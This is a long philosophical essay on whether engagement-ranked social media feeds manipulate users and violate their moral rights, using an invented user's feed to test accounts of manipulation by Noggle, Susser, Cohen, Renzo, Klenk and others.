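# Manipulation as a violation of user rights in recommender systems

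## How feeds rank content and what a moral right is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to each one. It uses explicit feedback, such as ratings, and implicit feedback, such as views and clicks, as Deldjoo, He and colleagues explain in *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024). Recommender systems choose the posts on Facebook and X, the videos on YouTube and the songs on Spotify. The ordered stream of items a user sees is called a feed. Meta says its Facebook feed serves more than 2 billion people.

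Recommender systems took off in the 1990s, and developers built them mostly for business. In *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi argue that these systems deserve moral scrutiny because they shape what people want and guide what they choose. Critics go further and say that feeds manipulate their users. Much of that argument concerns harms such as lost sleep, anxiety in teenagers and false beliefs. A separate charge is that manipulation violates people's rights, and so wrongs them even when it causes no harm. To judge that charge, we need to know something about what the software does and what a right is.

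### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

When a user opens an app, the system first gathers a shortlist of candidates, because even after automated filters have removed posts that break the platform's rules, far too many remain to score in full. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on company posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents to reconstruct the common design, and puts the typical shortlist at around 500 items. In the version of X's code that Bekavac and Mayer traced in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the shortlist holds about 1,700 posts, drawn from both accounts the user follows and strangers.

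Next, machine-learning models predict how the user will respond to each candidate. They separately predict the chance of a like, the chance of a comment and the time the user will spend watching, rather than producing a single number for "interest". The default ranking model in the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited produces 15 such probabilities for every post. Facebook uses more than 100 prediction models, which draw on thousands of signals about the user, the post and the person who shared it.

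The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted response)

Thorburn and colleagues found this structure in all the major news and social media recommenders for which they had public information. A weight can be negative when the response signals displeasure. The sum also tends to include terms unrelated to engagement (clicks, likes, comments, viewing time and the like), such as a penalty for news that is probably low-quality.

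The platform sorts the candidates by score, then adjusts the order before anyone sees it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the ranking code that X published in August 2026, describes one such adjustment, in which the second post by any one author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, so that a prolific account cannot fill the screen. The platform inserts advertisements near the end of this process.

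Finally, the system records what the user does, and this record affects later rankings. The system uses it as input the next time the user opens the app. Meta, for example, lists among its signals how long a person spends watching video and how often that person has viewed content of the same type. Engineers also use past engagement to train the prediction models.

The weights in the formula are the platform's judgments about what each reaction is worth, as Li and Gao point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), whereas the predictions are forecasts that can be checked against what users do. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the weights it published in August 2026, X cut the reply to 5.0. Platforms change these numbers often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*,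 and outsiders seldom see them. The older X repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited lists 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, because the company kept the working values elsewhere.

### Mara's feed

Take an invented user, Mara, who enjoys cooking. Her feed uses only two predictions, the probability that she will like an item and the average number of seconds she will watch it:

score = 5 × P(like) + 0.1 × expected seconds watched

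Two videos compete for the top place.

| Video | P(like) | Expected seconds | From likes | From viewing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.20 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Diet | 0.02 | 40 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The diet video ranks first by a wide margin, although Mara is ten times less likely to like it. Nearly all of its score comes from viewing time, and the formula counts those 40 seconds the same whether she would watch out of fascination, disbelief or worry about her own weight.

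The order of Mara's feed depends on the weights as well as her behaviour. If the weight on likes rises from 5 to 16 and every prediction about her stays the same, the cooking video moves ahead. The same can happen with real weights. In August 2026, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X weighted a predicted like at 0.5 and each predicted second of viewing at 0.004. On those two terms alone, the diet video still wins, by 0.170 to 0.148. According to Mick, a user who reads the company's code releases, X had raised the weight on likes to 0.708 by December (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). If the weight on viewing stayed the same, the cooking video would now win, by 0.190 to 0.174. X's full formula has many more terms, so this sum doesn't show its actual ranking. But a small change in one weight, which Mara would never notice, is enough to change which video she sees first.

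She watches the diet video for longer than predicted. The system raises its prediction for the next diet video, perhaps to 44 seconds, which gives a score of 4.5. More diet videos reach the top of her feed, where she has more chances to watch them. The cooking videos appear further down, where she seldom scrolls, so the system gathers little new evidence in their favour.

Suppose that after a month the system forecasts that Mara will watch a diet video for 60 seconds. She may have been curious about dieting all along, or the videos may have made her curious, and the viewing log would look the same in both cases.

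### What a feed can change

If the videos did give Mara the interest, her feed changed one of her *preferences*, meaning something she wants. A feed can also change what she believes and what she chooses, and it can change one of these three without changing the others.

Beliefs are the simplest case. Mara may come to think that bread is bad for her because the presenters of ten videos in a row said so. Political beliefs can change too. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes research with nearly 5,000 X users in which the algorithmic feed appeared to shift opinions in a conservative direction.

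Choices include buying the meal plan, skipping lunch, and the much smaller choice to keep scrolling, which Mara makes dozens of times an evening. Some platforms try to influence that smaller choice quite directly. Thorburn and colleagues name TikTok as a company whose weights favour retention and time spent in the app. A person's choices can change while their beliefs and preferences stay the same. At midnight Mara still wants to be asleep and knows she will be tired tomorrow, but she watches another video.

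Changes in preference are the hardest to establish. Li and Gao cite earlier work in which recommendations moved consumers' ratings of items towards the rating the system had predicted. This suggests that preferences may have changed, but a person's stated rating can shift without any change in how much they enjoy the item. Clicks and viewing times have a similar weakness because they directly record only choices, so researchers have to infer preferences and beliefs from them.

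Persuasion influences a person by giving them reasons to weigh. Coercion influences a person by cutting down their options until only one makes sense. Manipulation is influence that works in neither of these ways and that people usually find objectionable, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) observes that persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

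A doctor who explains to Mara what crash diets do to the body is persuading her, while an employer who threatens to sack her unless she loses weight is coercing her. Placing the diet video at the top of her feed does neither, because the video's position gives her no reasons, even if the presenter does, and she can put the phone down whenever she likes. That alone doesn't make the ranking manipulative. A librarian who puts some books at eye level also neither argues nor threatens, and few people would complain.

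### What a moral right is

A moral right, in the sense relevant here, is a claim on other people to act, or refrain from acting, in some way. They owe this to the person who holds the right, so each such right corresponds to a duty. If Mara has a right that her neighbour not read her letters, the neighbour has a duty to her not to read them. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out this pairing of claims and duties in the 1910s.

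The person who is owed a duty may not be the person who stands to lose if it is broken. Suppose Tom promises Mara that he will water her mother's garden, and then forgets. The mother loses her tomatoes, but Tom gave his word to Mara, so she can complain that he broke it. If it rains that week and the tomatoes thrive, nobody loses anything, but Tom has still let Mara down and owes her an apology.

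A person can be wronged without being harmed, and Milano and colleagues build their account of recommender systems on this distinction. A system can lower a user's utility, meaning roughly how well things go for that person, or it can violate the user's rights. Either effect can be immediate or can consist of exposure to a later risk. An inaccurate recommendation lowers utility immediately, while a leak of sensitive information violates the user's rights and exposes them to future trouble. They argue that exposing someone to risk can itself be a wrong, even if the danger never materialises, and compare this to a negligent doctor who wrongs a patient even if the patient recovers.

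The company that runs Mara's feed would owe her the duty, because the feed is software and software has no duties. To say that the feed wrongs Mara is to complain about the company, whose staff decide which responses to predict and how much each one counts. Tom's promise binds only Tom, but a right against manipulation, if there is one, would presumably bind everyone, as the right not to be hit does. The maker of the diet video and the seller of the meal plan would therefore have duties to Mara as well, though only the platform controls the order in which things reach her.

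The holder of a right can usually waive it by consenting. For example, a patient who consents to surgery waives their right over their own body, so the surgeon does not commit the assault that the same cut would otherwise be. The person must consent freely and understand what they are agreeing to, and the waiver covers only what they agreed to, so permission to remove an appendix does not cover removing a kidney. Similarly, if Mara agrees to a feed that sorts posts by what she is likely to enjoy, she has not obviously agreed to one that changes what she enjoys.

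Acting against a right can be permissible even if the holder has not waived it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who, caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Philosophers call any act against a right an *infringement*, and an infringement without sufficient justification a *violation*. The hiker infringes the owner's property right but does not violate it, because the need to stay alive justifies the act. Most people think the hiker still owes the owner for the furniture. If the owner had lent the hiker the key and offered the firewood, using them would not have infringed any right.

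The distinction matters for feeds because platforms sometimes influence people for good reasons. A platform might secretly steer a user with an eating disorder away from videos that praise starvation. If she has a right against this kind of hidden steering, the platform has infringed it, perhaps with ample justification. Susser and colleagues allow for such cases. On their view, calling a practice manipulative identifies a harm in it, which a greater benefit might outweigh. Rights theorists generally require more than a greater total benefit to justify infringing a right. Slightly more enjoyment for each of a million other users would not normally justify infringing Mara's right, even if their combined gains exceeded her loss.

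A legal right exists because a legislature or court created it, and it holds only where that law applies. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires the largest platforms to offer users in the EU at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling them. A moral right does not depend on a legislature or court. If Mara has a moral right not to be manipulated, she has it wherever she lives, and that right may be one reason for a legislature to pass a law. A platform may also comply with every statute and still wrong its users, or break a disclosure rule without wronging anyone in particular.

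The complaint against Mara's feed is that the company wrongs *her* by the way it ranks what she sees, whether or not it harms her. This is narrower than the worry that feeds harm the public by coarsening politics or spreading falsehoods. The complaint could still be sound if the diet videos led Mara to eat better and she became healthier. If she instead knowingly asked for a feed that would push her to lose weight, and it made her ill, she would have suffered a harm, but the company would not have violated her right if her consent covered what it did. Anyone who makes the complaint therefore has to show that people have a right against this sort of influence, that ranking by predicted response can amount to it, that Mara has not waived the right, and that the company has no sufficient justification.

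## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Mara complains that the company manipulates her, so the definition of manipulation matters. Philosophers began writing papers on the question in the 1970s and still don't agree on a definition. They mostly argue from cases. One philosopher proposes a definition, and others look for an obvious example of manipulation that it excludes or an innocent act that it includes.

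The same cases come up repeatedly in discussions of manipulation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his faithful wife, Desdemona, is having an affair, partly by getting her handkerchief into another man's possession. Nobody doubts that Iago manipulates him. Most people would also use the word for a teenager who nags for a new phone or a relative who guilt-trips someone, but not usually for a health agency that prints a diseased lung on cigarette packets or a candidate who buys a suit for an interview.

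The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, is a good survey of these arguments. Noggle has his own theory, which Cohen (2025) attacks in *An Elusive Concept*, along with most rival theories.

Arguments from cases are only as good as the intuitions behind them. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, ask who "we" are when philosophers appeal to what we would say, since philosophers' intuitions may be peculiar to educated people in rich Western countries. A unanimous verdict on Iago is therefore better evidence than a split verdict on where a cafeteria should put its salad. Recommender feeds are more like the cafeteria case, so intuitions about them are weaker evidence.

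### Influence that bypasses reason

One simple proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The popular idea of subliminal advertising supports this. The words "Drink Coke" flash on a screen too briefly to notice, and the viewer buys a Coke without thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like this, but if it did, it would clearly be manipulation.

If bypassing means that reasoning plays no part, hardly anything else would qualify as manipulation. Othello and the nagged parent would not be victims of it, because Othello reasons constantly and the parent has thought about the phone far more than they wanted to.

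Some philosophers define manipulation more broadly, as any influence that works by something other than reasons. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This broader definition covers nagging and guilt trips, but it may also cover innocent influence. A picture of a diseased lung may give a smoker no new information and still affect her through her feelings. A job candidate wears a suit to impress the panel, though it is poor evidence of how he will perform on an ordinary day, and Cohen remarks that we would normally call this "dressing appropriately".

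A defender can reply that feelings are sometimes part of reasoning well. The photograph may help the smoker feel the true size of a danger she had known only as a statistic. This reply works fairly well for the photograph but is not much help with the suit. It also requires someone to say which appeals to feeling are fair, which is roughly what we wanted to learn from the definition.

Manipulation can also work through good arguments. Moti Gorin, whose example Cohen retells, imagines a man called Jacques who is convinced that he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, hoping that he will kill himself. After careful reflection, Jacques does. James manipulated him even though Jacques's reasoning worked exactly as it should.

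On the strict version, Mara's platform probably doesn't manipulate her, since she reads a title, decides to watch and thinks about what she hears. To show otherwise, we would need evidence that a video's position makes her tap before she has thought about it. On the loose version, every ranking is manipulation, and so is what the librarian does by putting books at eye level. James's case is more useful here because even a scientifically sound diet video could be part of a manipulation, depending on why someone put it in front of her.

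### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Their example is someone who wants their partner to clean the house and falsely announces that the partner's mother is coming to visit. This kind of influence doesn't require a lie. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when a surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than when the surgeon says that 10% die, and few patients will notice that the wording affected their choice.

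Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. When a teenager nags or guilt-trips a parent, the parent knows what the teenager is doing and why. Noggle made the point in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), long before anyone applied the idea to feeds, that playing on someone's emotions can work even when they are aware of it.

Susser and colleagues answer that people who openly tempt or guilt others are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing, so they have only attempted manipulation. They argue that once I know someone is trying to influence me, I can take this into account like anything else that bears on my decision. This seems right about a clumsy flatterer but wrong about the teenager, who hides nothing and whose method depends on the parent knowing that it will continue tomorrow.

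Other philosophers have suggested that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is as obvious as the nagging. So manipulation does not have to go unnoticed, and hidden influence is at most one kind of manipulation.

Manipulation that targets a person's particular vulnerabilities may be the kind that matters most online. Susser and colleagues point out that digital platforms, unlike billboards, record what each person responds to and can rearrange what that person sees while they are looking at it. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements.

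Mara knows that software picks her videos. She doesn't know how much her viewing time counts, and she would struggle to find out which prediction put a given video at the top. Whether she is aware of the influence depends on how much detail awareness requires, which the definition doesn't specify.

Secrecy alone wouldn't make the ranking manipulative, because the definition also requires the manipulator to exploit a weakness. If Mara watches because she likes learning about food, the ranking may be obscure to her without exploiting a weakness. If she watches because she can't look away from anything about weight, and the system has in effect learned this, the charge of manipulation is much stronger. We would need to know what she understands about the ranking and what keeps her watching.

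### Trickery, and what deserves attention

On Noggle's 1996 account, acting manipulatively means trying to lead someone astray by making their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, a desire should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago, for example, gives Othello a false belief and a jealousy that nothing in his marriage warrants.

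This account explains the diseased lung well. Noggle's example is a vivid description of starving children that aims to make the listener feel as sad as the facts deserve. He calls this "non-rational counselling" because it moves the listener towards the standard. The same technique can therefore be counselling or manipulation, depending on whether the speaker means to move the listener towards the standard or away from it. The interview suit is harder to explain, because the candidate intends the panel to form a better impression than its evidence supports, but he doesn't seem to be a manipulator. Cohen takes this as a sign that how much of this influence we tolerate depends on social convention rather than on any ideal of rationality.

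Claudia Mills draws the line a little differently. She says that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. That would describe a presenter who tells Mara about a study he knows to be worthless, but not the ranking, which offers her no reasons at all. Anne Barnhill stays closer to Noggle but adds that the lapse is typically not in the person's interest, so on her account we would also have to ask whether the diet videos are bad for Mara.

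Noggle's standard for attention is the part of his account that matters most for feeds. Ideally, he says, a person attends to a belief if and only if it is both true and relevant to the situation at hand. A manipulator can violate this standard with red herrings that are true, or with so much irrelevant information that the person overlooks the relevant facts. Emotions can have a similar effect because they make some things more noticeable and others less so.

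Noggle imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, who are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. Jack brings up her job because he knows she will give in if she is anxious. Everything he tells her is true, and she already knew it.

Now suppose that every diet video in Mara's feed is accurate. The bread contains the calories the presenter says it does, and the people on screen really did lose the weight. Mara's weight is healthy, but she sleeps badly, and her doctor has told her to do something about it. In one evening she sees 18 videos about weight and none about sleep. She might not form any false beliefs, even about her own body. But she now thinks about her weight whenever she sits down to eat, and she has forgotten what the doctor said.

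Each presenter only made a video about their favourite subject. The ranking, not the presenters, determined how much of each subject Mara saw, and its formula has no term for whether a subject matters to her. A definition of manipulation that covered only false beliefs would therefore miss much of what a feed can do to someone.

The order of true statements can also mislead. Cohen describes someone who wants a colleague to be furious with Y over a blunder that Z committed. He describes the blunder truthfully but doesn't name Z until several sentences in. By then the colleague is already angry with Y, and learning the truth doesn't fully dispel that anger.

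One objection is that relevance depends on what a person is trying to do. Jill had a decision to make, but Mara is on the sofa after work, and if she only wants to unwind, diet videos may be as relevant as anything else. A cooking magazine is entirely about food, and nobody accuses it of misdirecting its readers. The standard for attention applies more strongly when a feed bears on a decision Mara has to make, such as whether to skip lunch or buy the meal plan.

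Noggle admits that nobody has a procedure for working out what is relevant, and that reasonable people disagree. He therefore goes by what the influencer believes, just as we judge a lie by what the liar believes. A presenter who sincerely thinks that Mara should worry about her weight does not manipulate her, even if he is badly wrong, while a cynic reading the same script does. By this test, whether the platform manipulates Mara depends on what the company thinks deserves her attention. The company may have no view at all, and Michael Klenk would count that carelessness itself as manipulation.

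Cohen also offers a case of manipulation in which nobody is led into error. A beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father in front of his children. The father gives money, acting on values he really holds. Noggle could reply that the beggar merely drew attention to something true and relevant when the father was likely to notice it. This is a good reply, and intuitions about the beggar will probably differ.

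### Pressure and weakness of will

Nagging remains a problem for the trickery account, because the nagged parent may have no mistaken beliefs or feelings. In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Faden, Beauchamp and King treat such cases as manipulation and place them between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts a great deal.

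Cohen doubts that the amount of pressure separates persuasion from manipulation. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man offers you a million dollars for the same pair. You might find the million harder to resist, but only the gang member coerces you. Manipulation also often involves no pressure, as when someone mentions one option first because people tend to pick whatever they hear first. Most philosophers who write about pressure can accept this, because they claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

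Pressure explains little about Mara's feed, because she faces no penalty for closing the app. To show that the feed manipulates her through pressure, we would have to find some penalty that the company attaches to stopping.

In his 2025 book, Noggle argues that Iago's trickery and the teenager's pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake, a view he calls the Mistake Account. Trickery produces a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while pressure produces *akrasia*, or weakness of will, in which a person acts against their own judgment of what would be best. The teenager's parent, for example, thinks it would be better not to buy the phone but buys it to have a quiet evening.

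In one counterexample, your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you discuss it, your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. You now judge, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. Nobody tricked you, and your will was not weak. Cohen thinks your partner still manipulated you, and that seems right.

Noggle might once have answered that your partner changed your circumstances rather than you. In 1996 he set aside such cases, comparing them to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. But Cohen notes that Noggle's more recent work counts some changes to a person's surroundings as manipulation, so he would now find this answer harder to defend. The answer would also imply that most feeds don't manipulate their users, since the order of the videos is part of Mara's surroundings.

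The Mistake Account fits Mara's midnight viewing better than its rivals do. If the feed keeps her watching because her will is weak at that hour, it is exploiting the kind of mistake Noggle has in mind. On a Friday, though, she may have decided that staying up is worth it. To tell the two nights apart, we would need to know what Mara thought best at the time.

### Turning a person's agency against itself

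Unlike proponents of the bypassing account, Massimo Renzo (2025) thinks that manipulators need their victims to reason. In his view, a manipulator intentionally exploits a person's capacity to deliberate and act, so that the person responds badly to the reasons they have. The victim may do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Othello* fits this well, because the handkerchief deceives Othello only if he draws conclusions from evidence.

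As Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are several kinds of reasons, and Renzo has to say which count. If Mara skips lunch because ten presenters recommended doing so, she may be responding well to the reasons as she sees them but badly to the ones her doctor would give her.

One of Cohen's examples, which he aims at Noggle, also challenges Renzo. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby has no preference between them. Worried that Gabby might pick A, Daphne talks her into B. Once Gabby is used to B, Daphne talks her into C, and eventually into D. Every argument is reasonable, and Gabby never minded ending up with D. Cohen says that Daphne manipulated her, though Gabby's reasoning never failed. Renzo could respond that Gabby chose D partly because she had grown used to C, which is a weak reason.

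A feed can work in the same way. It might take Mara from ordinary recipes to light ones, then to calorie counting, and then to fasting, without any step seeming odd to her. Renzo would need to know why she took each step. If she thought about fasting and decided that it suited her, her agency is intact. If she tried it mainly because it came next in the feed, her curiosity has served the platform's goals.

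### A concept without sharp borders

Cohen (2025) concludes from these counterexamples that manipulation has no definition of the usual kind. *Manipulation* treats it as a "cluster concept" with ten criteria, none of which is necessary. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it comes to a textbook case. In Cohen's view, the idea of operating a person as if they were a machine unites the criteria.

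His ten criteria give a mixed result for Mara's feed.

| Cohen's criterion | Mara's feed |
|---|---|
| Kind of intention | The company wants viewing time; nobody may have wanted her to diet |
| Strength of intention | Strong for viewing time, perhaps absent for diet videos |
| Getting into the target's head | Partly, since the system predicts her responses |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | Yes if worry keeps her watching, no if interest does |
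| Bypassing or subverting rational control | More plausible at midnight than at lunch |
| Nontransparency | Considerable, since she can't see the weights |
| Effect on the target | Depends on what happens to her eating and sleep |
| Influence for the influencer's sake | Largely, if the company earns more when she watches more |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | Weak, since nobody has a plan for Mara in particular |
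| Low baseline expectation of influence | Weak, since she expects a feed to choose for her |

Cohen sets no threshold for manipulation, so this does not settle whether a case is manipulative. He thinks that we have to see whether it is, and that we notice things no formula lists. For example, David hopes that Dina will bring a friend to a party, and gives her an honest and excellent reason to attend. His private hope hardly matters if Dina asked for his advice, but it matters a good deal if he sought her out to offer it, knowing that she was attracted to him. Similarly, it may matter whether Mara searched for diet videos or the feed showed them unprompted.

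One may object that this account doesn't settle the borderline cases, where we most wanted help. Jongepier and Klenk make this less worrying by borrowing a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to count as one. But they also point out that if manipulative acts have no feature in common, no single moral reason can count against all of them. That is awkward for anyone who wants to claim a right against manipulation as such. Barnhill suggests worrying less about the word and asking which feature of an influence people object to, and whether they are right to object.

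The argument is still going on. De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation*, announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026 and comments from four other philosophers for March 2027.

### When some order is unavoidable

A platform might object that this argument would make any ranking manipulative, because something has to come first. Even a chronological feed favours the most recent posts. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge" (a change in how choices are laid out that steers people without forcing them), similarly argue that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so it might as well be the healthy food.

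A feed must have some order, but a company still has to answer for the order it picks and its reasons for picking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good analogy. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He notices a rival for the same job near the door and deliberately bumps him onto the platform just as the door closes. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some passengers, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train on purpose.

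The reply defeats the defence, but it doesn't show that choosing an order on purpose is manipulative, and the librarian is still innocent. To show manipulation, we need one of the accounts above, and their defenders disagree even about the cafeteria. Susser and colleagues find placing food at eye level plausibly manipulative because it works outside the customer's awareness, whereas a nutrition label prompts people to think. Noggle objects that being at eye level has nothing to do with whether a food is worth eating. Cohen sees nothing wrong with a customer taking the salad in front of him, since lunch breaks are short and he has better things to do than inspect every shelf.

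Cohen's point only partly applies to feeds. Watching whatever comes first makes sense for Mara if the order roughly matches what she wants. The habit serves her less well if the order is based on how long she is likely to keep watching, and she can't easily tell which order she is getting.

In its defence, the company could also point out that Jones, in the subway case, meant to push his rival, while nobody at the company decided to show Mara diet videos. Its staff assigned a weight to viewing time, and the software selected the videos that would keep her watching.

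## Whether a ranking algorithm can manipulate without intending to

Most definitions of manipulation assume a manipulator who is trying to influence someone, so the company can argue in its defence that nobody meant to do anything to Mara.

The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson describe a harder case in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds a system to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting. The system measures interest by viewing time for videos and by clicks for advertisements. After some training, it starts showing Americans of all political views far-right videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers enjoy the videos, while others find them repulsive but keep watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen.

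If the horrified viewers were manipulated, it is hard to say who manipulated them. The engineer only wanted to show people things that already interested them, and the software has no intentions.

### Intent and accident

If manipulation requires intent, as Susser and colleagues hold, nobody manipulated these viewers. The system may still have harmed people, and the engineer may still have a duty to fix it, but the complaint could not be that it manipulated them.

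An example from Pepp and her co-authors shows why philosophers want some such requirement. Daniel has been sober for three months, after leaving a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but she obviously hasn't manipulated him.

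Requiring a conscious intention rules out too much, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Kate Manne's story of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, yet Joan has no such plan in mind. Young children also manipulate their parents before they can form complicated intentions. Joan's intention may be unconscious, but that doesn't help us decide whether software can manipulate.

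The defence also understates what the company intends. Its staff made viewing time count in the ranking because they want Mara to watch for longer, though they didn't intend to achieve this through her worries about her weight. So the defence works only if manipulation requires intending to lead someone astray or exploit a weakness, not merely intending to influence them.

Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate someone without realising it, if they aim to get that person to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. We could extend this to software by calling an algorithm manipulative when its designers took too little care to prevent it from manipulating people. The fault would then lie with the designers. But a company that tested its feed thoroughly and watched for trouble would not be a manipulator, even if the feed ended up keeping a user awake every night.

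Pepp and colleagues define manipulation without reference to intent. In their view, a feature is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency helps explain why the feature is there. Such an explanation doesn't require a designer. An orchid, for example, has its scent partly because the scent attracts insects. The stranger's face doesn't meet the second condition, because Daniel's reaction to it doesn't help explain why she looks as she does. The Instagram system does, since it shows the far-right videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

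We can apply this test without knowing what the engineer intended, but we still need to know something about Mara's state of mind. The system ranked the diet video first because it predicted that she would watch it for 40 seconds. If she would have chosen to spend those 40 seconds on it after thinking it over, the ranking did not bypass her judgment. If she keeps watching because she is worried, her worry is part of why the prediction is so high, and the ranking is manipulative.

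The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a compromise view to Pepp and colleagues, that manipulation in the full sense requires intent but technology can manipulate in a looser sense. However, in their own post they make the bolder claim that algorithms "really can manipulate people". Sven Nyholm's term, "manipulation-like" influence, suits the compromise better. The wording matters because a right against manipulation might not cover influence that merely resembles it. To decide whether it does, we would have to ask what people object to in manipulation. An objection to being schemed against would not apply to Mara's feed, since nobody is scheming against her, but an objection to losing control over how she makes up her mind may apply in full.

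### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's account looks at why the manipulator chose one method of influence over another. As Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), persuasion at its best shows people why they have reasons to do, believe or feel something. A manipulator wants an effect and picks whatever method will produce it, without caring whether the method shows people their reasons. Klenk's earlier article *(Online) Manipulation* puts this as a definition with two conditions. M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if

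- M aims for S to do, think or feel something, by means of some method; and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Neither condition requires secrecy, harm or false beliefs. Klenk used to call such influence "careless" but switched to "indifferent", since manipulators often plan carefully. He compares them to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a bullshitter, someone who doesn't care what is true, unlike a liar, who tries to say something false.

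The account covers some cases that are difficult for competing accounts. Klenk borrows Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. She would frighten the voters instead if that worked better. Klenk counts her as a manipulator, however good her arguments are, and he could say the same about James, who argued Jacques out of his faith to get his money.

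To apply this to software, Klenk replaces the manipulator's aim with the function of a design. A subscription that is very hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers locked in, even if we can't find anyone who intended it. His main example is YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system's function is to keep people engaged, and almost nothing limits how it does this. If it offers someone an extremist video, it does so because the video is likely to hold their attention, without checking whether the video gives them any reason to watch.

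Mara's feed fits this description. The diet video outscored the cooking video 4.1 to 2.2, and it would have done so whether or not she had any reason to watch it. Klenk's account has an advantage over the others because we can apply it without knowing what keeps her watching. But if the cooking video had won, it would have been manipulative too, because the same formula would have chosen it. On Klenk's view, the company manipulates Mara even on evenings when she is glad to have seen everything in her feed.

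In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) accepts that influence chosen for a purpose other than revealing reasons is manipulative even if it happens to reveal them, while a sincere attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulative even if it fails. He points out that we talk about deception the same way, since a deceiver may accidentally lead someone to believe the truth.

*Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* is less convincing when it argues that a platform that maximises engagement cannot also aim to reveal reasons to its users. People often maximise one thing within limits set by another. A driver can get to town as fast as the speed limit allows, and a platform could maximise viewing time using only videos that people later say were worth watching.

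Klenk also suggests that software may be unable to avoid manipulating people, because it handles only correlations and doesn't understand what a reason is. This seems inconsistent with his later use of functions. If a system can have the function of keeping people engaged without wanting anything, another system could have the function of showing people their reasons without understanding them, as the index of a medical textbook does.

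### A library shelf and a chronological feed

Klenk's account of manipulation is broad. It covers a school board that rearranges a cafeteria so that pupils pick healthier food, and a mother who promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed. Klenk admits that it would also cover very many sales. It may even cover anything that puts items in order.

A library might keep its most-borrowed books on a shelf by the door. If the librarian set up the shelf because a book's popularity is some evidence that it is worth reading, and labelled it so that readers would know why the books were there, she chose it to show them a reason. The reason may be weak, but the shelf isn't manipulative. Now suppose the shelf holds the same books, but the council funds the library according to the number of loans, and the librarian would have filled the shelf with anything people grab on their way out. On Klenk's account,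 she is now manipulating her readers.

A chronological feed would not be manipulative if a platform chose it because people following the news have a reason to read the latest posts first and because they can easily see how the feed works. If the platform simply needed some order and did not aim to influence anyone, Klenk's first condition would not be met. But if the platform wanted people to keep coming back, and chose to show the newest posts first because that kept them checking, the feed would be manipulative even though it makes no predictions about anyone.

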